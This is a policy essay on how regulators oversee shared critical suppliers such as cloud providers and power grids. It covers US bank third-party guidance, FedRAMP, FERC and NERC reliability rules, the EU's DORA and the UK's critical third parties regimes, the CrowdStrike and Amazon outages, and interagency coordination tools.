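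Under the 2023 guidance, a bank in this position should record what it could not find out, look for other evidence, add its own controls, and then either accept the remaining risk or use another supplier. That advice works for office furniture, but a bank that rejects one cloud provider can choose only among two or three others with much the same standard contract. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, refused to support the guidance. One reason, according to RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023), was that it left out practical tools that had accompanied the Federal Reserve's earlier advice.

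The last of the five steps may be the least realistic. Running core operations on several public clouds at once would be the quickest way out of a failing one, but no institution told Treasury that it could do this. Small banks have a similar problem with "core providers", the companies that run their main account systems. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) points to exit fees and opaque pricing that can keep a bank from leaving. A bank's exit plan may therefore satisfy an examiner even if the bank couldn't carry it out.

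The work is also repetitive. If 500 banks each send one provider 200 questions, its staff must answer 100,000, most of them nearly identical, and each bank then judges the answers alone. Physical inspections are duplicated too. Cloud companies told Treasury that they could not admit every customer's auditors without weakening security for the others, which seems reasonable when one building holds thousands of firms' data. Some firms have begun to share the work through joint audits and certificates, which the 2023 guidance allows, though each bank must still decide whether the results fit its own use.

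The most serious weakness of this approach is that the sector can become fragile even if every customer chooses its supplier carefully. Suppose that 100 banks run their own computers, and each bank's computers fail on one random day a year. Ten banks would almost never fail on the same day. If all 100 move to a provider that fails one day every five years, each bank cuts its downtime by 80%, but all 100 now fail on the same day. An examiner who looks at any one bank should approve the move.

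Nobody knows how close American finance is to this position. Treasury found no common way to measure which banks depend on the cloud for critical work, and the regulators' legal powers are so divided that "no single agency can see across the many use cases". The 18 federal and state bodies on the committee that Treasury chairs could not work out the extent of the dependence from their separate examinations either. Treasury promised to study how to measure it and set up a steering group. In 2024 Treasury and an industry council published a shared vocabulary and advice on contract terms, but work on concentration was still to come, according to Moody's.

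### The proposal of September 2026

The agencies now plan to replace the 2023 guidance. Their draft is shorter, no longer lists what to seek in contracts, and tells examiners to give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its own risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The comment period runs until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

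This should reduce paperwork. The trade groups had complained that some examiners treated the old text as a checklist, but they also asked the agencies to keep its detail because banks rely on it in negotiations. A small bank that can no longer point to a federal document when it asks for audit reports will probably get fewer of them. In announcing the proposals, the regulators acknowledged that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

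### FedRAMP: one assessment for many agencies

The US government faced the repetition problem as a customer. Each federal agency had to approve the security of every computer system it used, so ten agencies that wanted the same cloud service might assess it ten times. In December 2011 the White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to let them share one assessment. It works in four steps:

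1. The provider documents how it meets a list of security controls from NIST, the federal standards agency. A service that handles moderately sensitive data must currently meet 323 of them.
2. An accredited private assessor, whom the provider pays, tests the controls.
3. A federal agency reviews the results, asks for repairs and authorises the service. Until 2024 a joint board of three departments could do this too.
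4. Other agencies read the same file and issue their own authorisations without repeating the tests. The provider keeps reporting on its security, and an assessor returns every year.

NIST validates encryption products in much the same way, with the same awkward feature that the supplier chooses and pays its examiner.

Agencies reuse the assessments. GAO, the congressional auditor, counted 926 authorisations at 24 large agencies in mid-2019, up from 390 two years earlier. FedRAMP listed roughly 150 approved services at the time, so each assessment supported about six authorisations on average. By April 2023 authorisations had grown by about another 60%. FedRAMP's public website also shows which agencies use each service. Treasury could not find this basic record of dependence for banks.

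Approval was expensive. MeriTalk, an industry-backed group, claimed in 2016 that it had come to cost $4 million to $5 million and take two years. GAO later collected estimates from agencies and providers ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and found that agencies did not track the costs consistently. A provider also usually needed an agency to sponsor it, which was hard to arrange without existing federal customers. These barriers hurt small companies most and left agencies with fewer services to choose from.

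In its 2019 audit, GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP as required. One was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. It also found that the budget office was not effectively monitoring compliance. In 2022 Congress wrote FedRAMP into law and told agencies to presume that an existing assessment is adequate, which gives cautious officials less reason to repeat it.

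Approval did not guarantee good security either. Microsoft's email service had FedRAMP approval when, in 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the State and Commerce departments. They took about 60,000 messages from State alone. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion. A federal review board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older approvals and hold special reviews after serious incidents.

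The programme announced a redesign, called FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Providers no longer need a sponsor, and instead of long written descriptions they supply evidence that computers can check repeatedly, such as proof that every administrator logs in with a second factor. FedRAMP tried this first on low-risk services and extended the pilot to moderate-risk ones from late 2025 into 2026. It approved more than 100 services in the 2025 fiscal year, over twice the previous year's total. Most of these came through the old route as staff cleared a backlog, so the increase is little evidence of how well the new method works. Automated checks suit a service that changes every week, but they cover only the things someone has thought to measure.

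In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to approving AI chat services for federal workers. Its approval covers how such a service protects an agency's data. It doesn't cover whether the model gives correct answers, so an agency that wants to use the service to assess benefit claims still has to test its accuracy itself.

Private firms gain little from FedRAMP directly, since the security files are open only to the government and its contractors. The FDIC is now considering a similar scheme for banks, in which an independent body would certify that suppliers meet the federal guidelines so that many banks could rely on one review, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, welcomes the plan but argues that no certificate can account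 for the risks of a particular partnership. The Capital One case supports this argument, because a certificate for Amazon could have covered its buildings, staff and credentials service, but the firewall that let Thompson in belonged to the bank.

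## Power grids and cloud providers: supervising the shared supplier directly

Third-party risk management leaves each bank to check cloud suppliers such as Amazon, which most banks cannot do well. Governments can instead give an authority power to supervise the supplier directly. The United States did this for interstate electricity in 1935, and the EU and the UK have recently begun to do it for the cloud companies that serve banks and insurers.

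### A price that no state could set

In 1917 the Narragansett company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to sell electricity to the Attleboro company, across the border in Massachusetts, for 20 years at a special rate. Attleboro then dismantled its own power plant. Generating costs rose, and in 1924 Rhode Island's utility commission found that Narragansett was losing money on the contract and raised the rate. Attleboro appealed.

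Rhode Island's utility commission lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927). The sale crossed a state line, and the Constitution does not let a state place a direct burden on interstate commerce. The Court also pointed out that if Rhode Island could raise the rate to help Narragansett's other customers, Massachusetts could cut it to help Attleboro's. The Court held that only Congress could regulate such a sale. Justice Brandeis dissented because he saw the problem as essentially local. Attleboro took less than 3% of Narragansett's electricity, Congress had passed no law regulating such sales, and Rhode Island was trying to protect more than 70,000 customers in the state.

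Brandeis had a point about this contract, but the majority was right to worry that two states could set conflicting prices for the same sale. The ruling immediately created what lawyers call the Attleboro gap, in which neither state could regulate the price and no federal agency had the power to.

Congress closed this regulatory gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935. A federal commission, now called the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to companies that resell the power). States kept control of retail sales to homes and businesses. Wholesale rates must be "just and reasonable", and FERC must replace any rate that isn't.

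The line between wholesale and retail still causes disputes because the two markets affect each other. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), power suppliers challenged a FERC rule on paying customers to use less electricity at peak times. They argued that this was a retail matter, but conceded that states could not regulate such payments in wholesale markets. The Court upheld the rule, partly because the suppliers' reading would have left nobody with authority over the practice.

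### The 2003 blackout

The 1935 Act dealt mainly with prices. Utilities handled reliability through NERC, an industry council they founded in 1968 after a blackout across the Northeast. NERC wrote operating rules but had no legal power to enforce them.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had not kept trimmed. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working, so its staff didn't realise how serious the problem was and didn't warn neighbouring grid operators in time. Then a major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the region. It left up to 50 million people in eight states and Ontario without power, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004).

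The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable and made mandatory reliability rules, with substantial penalties, its first priority. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that the inquiry found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. This is the strongest argument against the voluntary system, because the industry had already had the chance to learn from those outages.

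Congress made the rules mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. The arrangement works like this:

1. A NERC drafting team, mostly industry engineers, publishes a proposed standard for comment.
2. The industry votes. NERC sorts voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and gives each segment a limited weight. A proposal needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
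3. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can't write the text itself, but it can order NERC to deal with a particular problem.
4. Regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties. FERC can review these or open its own case.

The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to about $1.5 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

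NERC resembles NFPA, the private association behind the electrical code, but is subject to stronger public oversight because FERC reviews each standard before it becomes law. NERC also weights votes by industry segment, which makes it much harder to pack a vote the way one was packed over plastic conduit. The industry could still stall a standard that FERC had ordered by voting it down. After FERC objected in 2010, NERC gave its board power to act when such a vote fails. Electricity users fund NERC through charges that FERC approves, so it doesn't depend on fees from clients who could go elsewhere.

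The evidence that mandatory standards helped is suggestive at best. North America has not had a cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003 since then, but such blackouts were already rare. In September 2011 a cascade cut off about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico, and investigators again found that operators could not see what was happening on neighbouring systems. Mandatory rules gave auditors something to enforce, but nobody can show how many blackouts they prevented.

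### Users that must survive without the grid

Some sector regulators plan for grid failures anyway. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required reactors to withstand a complete loss of alternating current for a set time, typically four or eight hours, because the pumps that cool a reactor after it shuts down normally run on electricity. Nine US reactors shut down automatically in the 2003 blackout, and emergency diesel generators powered those that lost grid power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where a tsunami disabled the backup generators too, the commission ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators for longer emergencies.

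NERC wrote a standard that covers where the two regulators' responsibilities meet. Under it, a nuclear plant must tell grid operators what supply it needs, such as a minimum voltage, and the plant and the operators must agree on how to provide it. So neither regulator has to learn all of the other's subject.

Hospitals also need their own backup power. The standards that American hospitals follow require a generator to power life-support equipment and other essential circuits within ten seconds of an outage, and staff must test it every month. These rules protect patients only if the system is installed well. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in 2012, part of the backup system at NYU Langone's hospital failed, and staff evacuated about 300 patients.

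Backup works for electricity because electricity is standardised. A ventilator runs as well on a diesel generator as on a distant power station, provided the generator delivers the right voltage and frequency. A bank can't replace its cloud provider in the same way, because its software depends on that provider's particular services and won't simply run on another company's machines.

### Texas and the supplier's own suppliers

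In February 2021 a severe freeze brought the Texas grid within minutes of total collapse. Operators cut power to millions of homes, some for days, to prevent it. The state counted 246 deaths.

FERC and NERC investigated together. Frozen equipment caused about 44% of the unplanned generator failures, and fuel problems caused another 31%, mostly because natural gas did not arrive. Many gas wells and processing plants froze, which left power stations short of fuel. Utilities then cut power to areas that included other gas facilities, whose owners had never registered them as critical customers, and this reduced the gas supply further.

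Texas had one commission for electricity and another for oil and gas. Texas utilities have long limited their connections with other states, which keeps them outside most federal control of prices. Federal reliability standards apply there, but none required generators to prepare for cold. FERC and NERC had recommended such preparation after a similar freeze in 2011, and NERC had issued voluntary guidance. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023.

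Those standards do not cover the gas wells that supply power stations, and no federal body writes reliability rules for the wells. A 2021 Texas law requires generators and certain gas facilities to prepare for winter. The state got through a cold spell in January 2024 without cutting customers off, but that freeze was less severe than the one in 2021, and the state had added a good deal of solar and battery power. In December 2022 gas shortages contributed to power cuts in several southeastern states, and the joint inquiry called for legislation on gas reliability.

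The same problem arises with any shared supplier. Even when a regulator supervises the supplier directly and carefully, a failure at one of the supplier's own suppliers can undermine that oversight.

### Examining a bank's suppliers

American bank supervisors have had some direct power over suppliers since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which Congress passed when small banks were starting to share computers to process cheques. If a company performs certain services for a bank, such as bookkeeping or data processing, supervisors may examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must tell its supervisor about the arrangement within 30 days.

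The agencies use this power selectively. They examine the more important technology companies together, rate them and give the reports to client banks. They can also demand improvements. After Hurricane Sandy disrupted a New Jersey processing centre belonging to Jack Henry, a supplier to small banks, three federal agencies reached a formal agreement with the company in 2013 to improve its disaster recovery. A 2021 rule that rests partly on the same Act requires suppliers to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts services for four hours or more.

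Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon office in Virginia in April 2019. Data had been stolen from Capital One a few weeks earlier, but neither Capital One nor Amazon knew yet. A general visit can hardly be expected to catch one theft, but the episode does show that having the power to examine a cloud company is different from having enough staff and technical knowledge to find its weak points.

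The Act also covers only services to banks. A bank's supervisor can examine a company that a hospital or recruiter also uses, but only for what the company does for the bank. The federal credit union regulator had a similar power for a few years but lost it at the end of 2001, when Congress let the law expire. The regulator now has to rely on cooperation from suppliers or on the work of the banking agencies, even though credit unions and small banks often use the same software.

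### How the EU picks its critical providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It regulates those firms' own technology and lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities directly oversee any critical third party.

The EU's designation of critical suppliers starts with data that the US Treasury could not assemble. Every financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the authorities combined these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The EU rules then apply two stages. The first is a numerical screen for suppliers that support critical or important work at 10% or more of the firms in a category, such as banks, if those firms also hold at least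 10% of the category's assets. The screen also considers whether a supplier's users include at least one institution of global systemic importance or three of national systemic importance.

Supervisors then judge the suppliers that pass. Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, a law firm's note, lists four criteria:

- the damage that a large-scale failure of the provider could do;
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it;
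- how heavily each part of the financial sector depends on it;
- how easily its customers could replace it.

A company can object in writing before the decision. On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, including cloud providers, data centres, telecoms networks and financial technology specialists. The authorities will update the list every year.

One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each provider and can request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. The recommendations aren't binding, but a provider that rejects one must explain why, and the overseer can publish the refusal. As a last resort, supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

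The fines punish a refusal to cooperate, such as withholding documents or turning away inspectors. They can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million in total. This should be enough to make almost any provider hand over documents. But the overseer can't use the fines to make a provider fix a weakness that the documents reveal.

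The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank said about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside providers (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). The two figures count different things, and neither can show whether oversight works, because oversight had barely started.

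### The UK regime

The Bank of England began monitoring reliance on outside suppliers in 2017, and its financial stability committee concluded in 2021 that the growing dependence on a few cloud companies called for direct oversight. Parliament gave regulators the power to do this in 2023, and their rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But the rules bind only designated companies, and the Treasury made the first designations in July 2026.

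Under the statutory test, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) says officials must consider how much essential services depend on the supplier, and the number and type of its financial customers. Unlike the EU's rules, the test has no numerical thresholds. The Treasury generally acts on the regulators' recommendation, consults the supplier and expects to decide within about six months.

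The UK's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Neither the UK list nor the EU's includes specialist AI developers.

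The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the nine companies and can make binding rules for them. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and incident reports that go to the affected firms as well as the regulators. The incident reports would help the most in a crisis.

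Providers wanted to limit compliance costs, while the financial firms they serve wanted more accountability and information, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regulators have not yet decided how to recover the cost of the regime and are taking comments until 19 January 2027. In the EU, designated providers already pay annual fees.

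Oversight of a designated company extends only to the resilience of its services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A hospital may keep its records in the same Amazon data centre as a bank, but the three regulators have no duty to consider how an outage would affect the hospital. The hospital may still benefit if Amazon strengthens equipment that both use, but it gains nothing if Amazon meets a requirement with a support line or spare capacity reserved for banks.

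In a letter to Parliament quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury says that designation implies no judgement on a provider's quality and leaves banks fully responsible for their own arrangements. Some customers may still treat designation as a seal of approval. Morgan Lewis raises the related worry that providers on the EU list may argue that customers need fewer controls of their own now that a regulator is watching.

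### Fines and bans

The four schemes give regulators quite different means of making a supplier act:

| | US grid | US banking | EU finance | UK finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Companies that own, operate or use the main grid | Companies that perform certain services for banks | 19 designated companies | 9 designated companies |
| Main power | Binding standards and audits | Examination | Information, inspection and recommendations | Binding rules, information and expert reviews |
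| Strongest sanctions | About $1.5 million per violation per day | Formal agreements and orders, and pressure through client banks | Daily fines for refusing to cooperate; making banks leave | Public criticism; limits or a ban on serving financial firms |
| Main blind spot | Gas supply | Credit unions and other sectors | Other sectors | Other sectors |

UK regulators can't fine a designated provider. Their strongest sanction is to restrict it from serving financial firms, and the EU's final step is similar. Such a ban would hurt a cloud company, but it might hurt the banks more, since most could not move core systems quickly. Regulators and providers both know this, which weakens the threat. A ban on new contracts would be easier to carry out than an order to end existing ones.

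FERC does not have this difficulty. Disconnecting a utility would also punish the city that depends on it, so Congress let FERC impose fines large enough to matter while service continues. Banning a cloud company that serves a whole financial system would cause similar harm. The power to fine it for ignoring a safety requirement, as well as for withholding documents, would probably be more effective than the power to ban it.

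The EU and the UK do better than American bank supervisors at collecting information. The EU's registers show which firms depend on which supplier. From 18 March 2027, British regulators will require reports on incidents and important suppliers.

### Two outages as tests

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update supplied 21 pieces of data to a program that expected 20, which crashed both the program and Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already failed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks, broadcasters and hospitals lost systems. Researchers who scanned the networks of about 2,200 American hospitals found signs of disruption at roughly a third, although CrowdStrike disputed their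 methods.

The EU and UK regimes did not cover CrowdStrike when its update failed, because neither had designated any suppliers yet, and CrowdStrike is still on neither list. Designation might well have helped. The company sent this type of update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. An examiner could have found that out by asking how it releases updates, and the UK rules specifically require designated providers to manage changes to their systems. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the failure, but a financial regulator would have had to insist on them beforehand to prevent it, and hospitals and airlines would have benefited only because CrowdStrike used one process for everyone.

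The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 is a harder case. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service in Amazon's Virginia data centres. One copy, running late, replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address, so other software could not find it. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because other Amazon services had backlogs. The failure affected Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank customers and the tax authority's website.

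An examiner probably would not have found this error in advance, because it depended on unusual timing between two programs, which Amazon's own engineers had not foreseen. American bank supervisors had the power to examine Amazon throughout, and it made no difference. Designation could have limited the damage by letting regulators require Amazon to show which services in Britain depended on systems in Virginia, which British banks might not have known, and to report promptly to the banks during the outage.

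Amazon had no such duties because the UK Treasury had not designated it, although the rules had been in force for more than nine months. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees the Treasury, asked ministers why it had not been designated. The EU put Amazon on its list of designated providers four weeks after the outage. On the day the EU published the list, an outage at Cloudflare, which was not on it, disrupted services worldwide. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Morgan Lewis suggests that overseers could reach such companies by examining how designated providers choose their subcontractors. This would work only where a designated provider uses the company, but many banks and websites buy from Cloudflare directly.

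### American parents, European subsidiaries

The Virginia outage also raises a question of jurisdiction, because the Amazon company on the UK list is registered in Luxembourg and the system that failed was in the United States. The EU list also includes European subsidiaries, and risk managers doubt how much control it gives regulators over the subsidiaries' American parent groups, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026).

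Under EU law, financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The overseer can also inspect premises abroad if the company consents and the local authorities don't object. If either refuses, the overseer has to rely on the subsidiary's documents and on the threat to the company's European business, which is considerable for a company that earns billions from European customers.

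The UK Treasury told Parliament that it had tried to identify the most relevant company within each group. In November it looked beyond subsidiaries and named two American companies, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P. Naming them subjects them to UK rules but doesn't give British officials a right to enter offices in New York.

In January 2026 the three EU authorities signed a memorandum of understanding with the three UK regulators to share information and coordinate oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both lists, so the agreement could spare them duplicate requests and help regulators compare what each company tells them. Bloomberg's European director has asked for "a coherent global approach". The memorandum has no American party, but the officials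 with legal power to inspect Amazon's operations in Virginia on behalf of banks are American.

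## How regulators coordinate with one another: joint rules, joint examinations and lead agencies

EU and UK authorities have signed a memorandum of understanding to share what they learn about cloud suppliers. Such memoranda are the most common way for regulators to work together and one of the weakest. Regulators have stronger options, and a legislature or a president can sometimes force them to cooperate.

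### Four tools and who can enforce them

Freeman and Rossi sort the American tools into four groups, which differ in cost and in who can enforce them:

| Tool | Main cost | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult another agency | Staff time and delay, or deadlock if the other agency has a veto | Courts, if a statute imposes the duty |
| Memorandum of understanding | Negotiation, which can take months with many agencies | Usually nobody but the agencies that signed |
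| Joint rule | Heavy staff work at the start, and a new rulemaking for each change | Courts, and each agency against the firms it oversees |
| Central review by the president's staff | Delay near the end of the process | The president |

Duties to consult vary in strength. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their opinions and publish any prompt reply with its own response. The federal energy commission, which licenses dams, can reject another agency's recommendation only if following it would conflict with the law. The Interior Department can't issue certain rules on coal-mining waste at all until EPA agrees. Stronger duties make advice harder to ignore but give one agency more power to block another. Even a binding duty has little effect if the advice comes too late. Before the 2010 oil spill in the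 Gulf of Mexico, the agency that approved offshore drilling had apparently made its decisions by the time the government's ocean scientists raised concerns.

Agencies use memoranda to divide up tasks or promise each other information, often in fewer than ten pages. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by slow permits for power lines on federal land, told the Energy Department to coordinate the agencies involved. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. A second memorandum, in 2009, named a lead agency for each project, set deadlines and required a single file. The White House helped to negotiate it. Freeman worked there at the time and took part in several of the initiatives the article describes, so its favourable view of them is partly an insider's.

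US agencies rarely issue rules jointly. Of the 3,572 rules they issued in 2010, 139 (3.9%) were joint. The best-known example came that year, when the highway safety agency and EPA set standards for new cars together. Carmakers had faced the highway safety agency's fuel-economy limits in miles per gallon, EPA's greenhouse gas limits in grams per mile, and a third set of limits from California. The two agencies pooled their data and formed joint technical teams. They also had to reconcile their penalties, because fuel-economy law let a carmaker pay a fine instead of complying and clean air law did not. They gave small manufacturers a temporary alternative standard. Each agency kept its own computer model, so both remained independent.

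Under central review, White House staff read important draft rules and circulate them to other agencies for comment. By then, the agency that wrote a rule may be unwilling to change it. When Freeman and Rossi wrote in 2012, this review did not cover independent agencies such as the FTC and most bank regulators. A presidential order extended it to them in February 2025, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

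### Examining banks by the same handbook

Congress created the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council in 1978, and the council began work in March 1979. It brought together the five federal agencies that then supervised banks, savings institutions and credit unions. Congress worried that the agencies would compete for banks by supervising them leniently, and told the council to set uniform principles, standards and report forms.

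The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council has no power to write regulations or to check that its members follow its guidance. In 2001 it had about 15 staff and spent $6.2 million. Task forces of member-agency employees did most of the work, and they had to agree unanimously on a policy statement or refer it to the agency heads. The Banking Agency Offices of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council* (2002) concluded that the council was fulfilling its mission. That conclusion rested mainly on interviews with officials of the agencies under review and a count of published guidance, which is evidence of what the council produced but not of whether it made banks safer.

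The agencies agreed fairly easily on what to measure but could not agree on how to examine banks. They use the same quarterly financial reports and the same rating scale, on which examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 for matters such as its capital, loans and management. In 1981, after two years of work, a task force reported that the agencies might settle on common objectives and policies, but not on common methods, such as the detailed procedures that examiners follow on site.

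How quickly the agencies agreed depended on the problem. The council did well with the year 2000 computer bug, which had a fixed deadline and affected every member in much the same way. But the agencies took from 1993 to 2001 to finish a capital rule for banks that sell bundles of loans to investors and keep some of the risk. Two banks that held a lot of this risk, First National Bank of Keystone and Superior Bank, failed in 1999 and 2001 while the agencies were still drafting. The rule might not have saved Keystone, where managers had committed fraud. Officials told the inspectors general that the market kept changing faster than they could revise their proposals. The agencies finished only after their heads told staff to write broad principles instead of a detailed list.

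The council's handbook on information technology has also been slow to change. Examiners from all the member agencies use it, including when they jointly examine a technology company that serves many banks. The council published its booklet on computer operations in 2004 and replaced it in 2021. It replaced its booklet on software development, also from 2004, in 2024. Cloud computing grew from almost nothing into a basic part of banking during those years. The council issued shorter statements on the cloud in 2012 and 2020, but a shared handbook is a slow way to keep up with new technology.

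*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) tests whether federal and state examiners rate the same banks consistently. The two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Neither can choose to visit when a bank is in trouble, so a lasting difference between their ratings must come from the examiners. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did, although both used the same scale. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

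The paper also found more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors, though this evidence is weaker because states differ in many other ways. The paper compares federal and state officials, so it can't show how much the council's federal members differ from one another. But it does show that officials using the same scale can reach different judgements.

Agencies can also cooperate well and change little. Every ten years the federal banking agencies must jointly review their regulations to find unnecessary ones. GAO's *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026) found that they coordinated this well, with clear roles and frequent meetings. Between 2014 and 2023 they issued 41 final rulemakings that cited the review, but only seven of these cited a public comment from it. The agencies still issue much of their guidance jointly, including guidance on models in 2026.

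### One identity-theft rule, several enforcers

An identity thief may use the same stolen details to open a phone account and apply for a car loan. In December 2003 Congress told the banking agencies, the credit union regulator and the FTC to write joint rules against identity theft. They proposed rules in 2006 and published the final version in November 2007, nearly four years after the law.

The "red flags" rules require a firm to have a written programme for spotting signs of identity theft in its customers' accounts. The firm must decide which signs are relevant, look for them, respond when they appear and keep the programme up to date. The agencies gave 26 examples, such as an identity document that looks altered or an address that doesn't match the one on a credit report. A bank and a phone company can choose different signs, so the same rules can accommodate differences between industries.

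Each agency put nearly the same text in its own regulations and enforced it against its own firms, but on different schedules. Banks had to comply from 1 November 2008. The FTC, which covered most other businesses, postponed enforcement five times, until the end of 2010. The rules applied to any "creditor", which Congress had defined by reference to an older lending law and which could include almost anyone who bills after doing the work. Doctors and lawyers objected. The American Bar Association sued and won in a federal trial court in 2009, and in December 2010 Congress narrowed the definition.

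The identity theft rules' wide coverage delayed their enforcement, but it was also the reason for making them jointly. Banking agencies acting alone could have moved faster, but they would have left out phone companies and car dealers. After the financial reform of 2010, the securities and derivatives regulators took over the rules for their own firms, and in 2013 they jointly adopted a version close to the original, which kept the rules consistent. How much identity theft the rules prevented is a separate question. The delayed enforcement could help answer it, since banks had to comply two years before other businesses.

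### One technique, three agencies

By the mid-1980s scientists could insert genes into plants, animals and microbes. The White House decided that existing laws were adequate and that agencies should regulate the products, whatever technique was used to make them. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, divided most of the work among three agencies and called for a lead agency where their responsibilities overlapped.

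Three agencies divide the oversight of maize that makes its own insecticide. The Department of Agriculture decides whether farmers can plant it without a permit, based on whether it could be a plant pest. EPA assesses the insecticide and sets limits on it in food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the safety of the rest of the food, usually through a voluntary consultation with the developer. The developer has to deal with all three, but each agency works on a subject it already knows.

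Coordination was weakest where one agency's decision depended on another's work. In 1998 EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed only, because the agency could not rule out that the insecticide in it caused allergies in people. EPA assumed that the company and its farmers would keep the crop out of human food. But American grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms, and no agency was routinely testing food for StarLink. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found it in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Federal scientists later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the maize had caused them. EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone.

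Other products fell outside the framework because of how their makers had built them. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants through its authority over plant pests, which include a bacterium that developers commonly used to carry new genes into plants. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass whose developer had shot the genes in with a device instead. In 2016 it reached a similar conclusion about a mushroom altered with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Neither decision was a finding that the product was safe. In practice jurisdiction still depended on the technique, which the framework was supposed to avoid. The department rewrote its rules in 2020 to focus on a plant's traits, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024.

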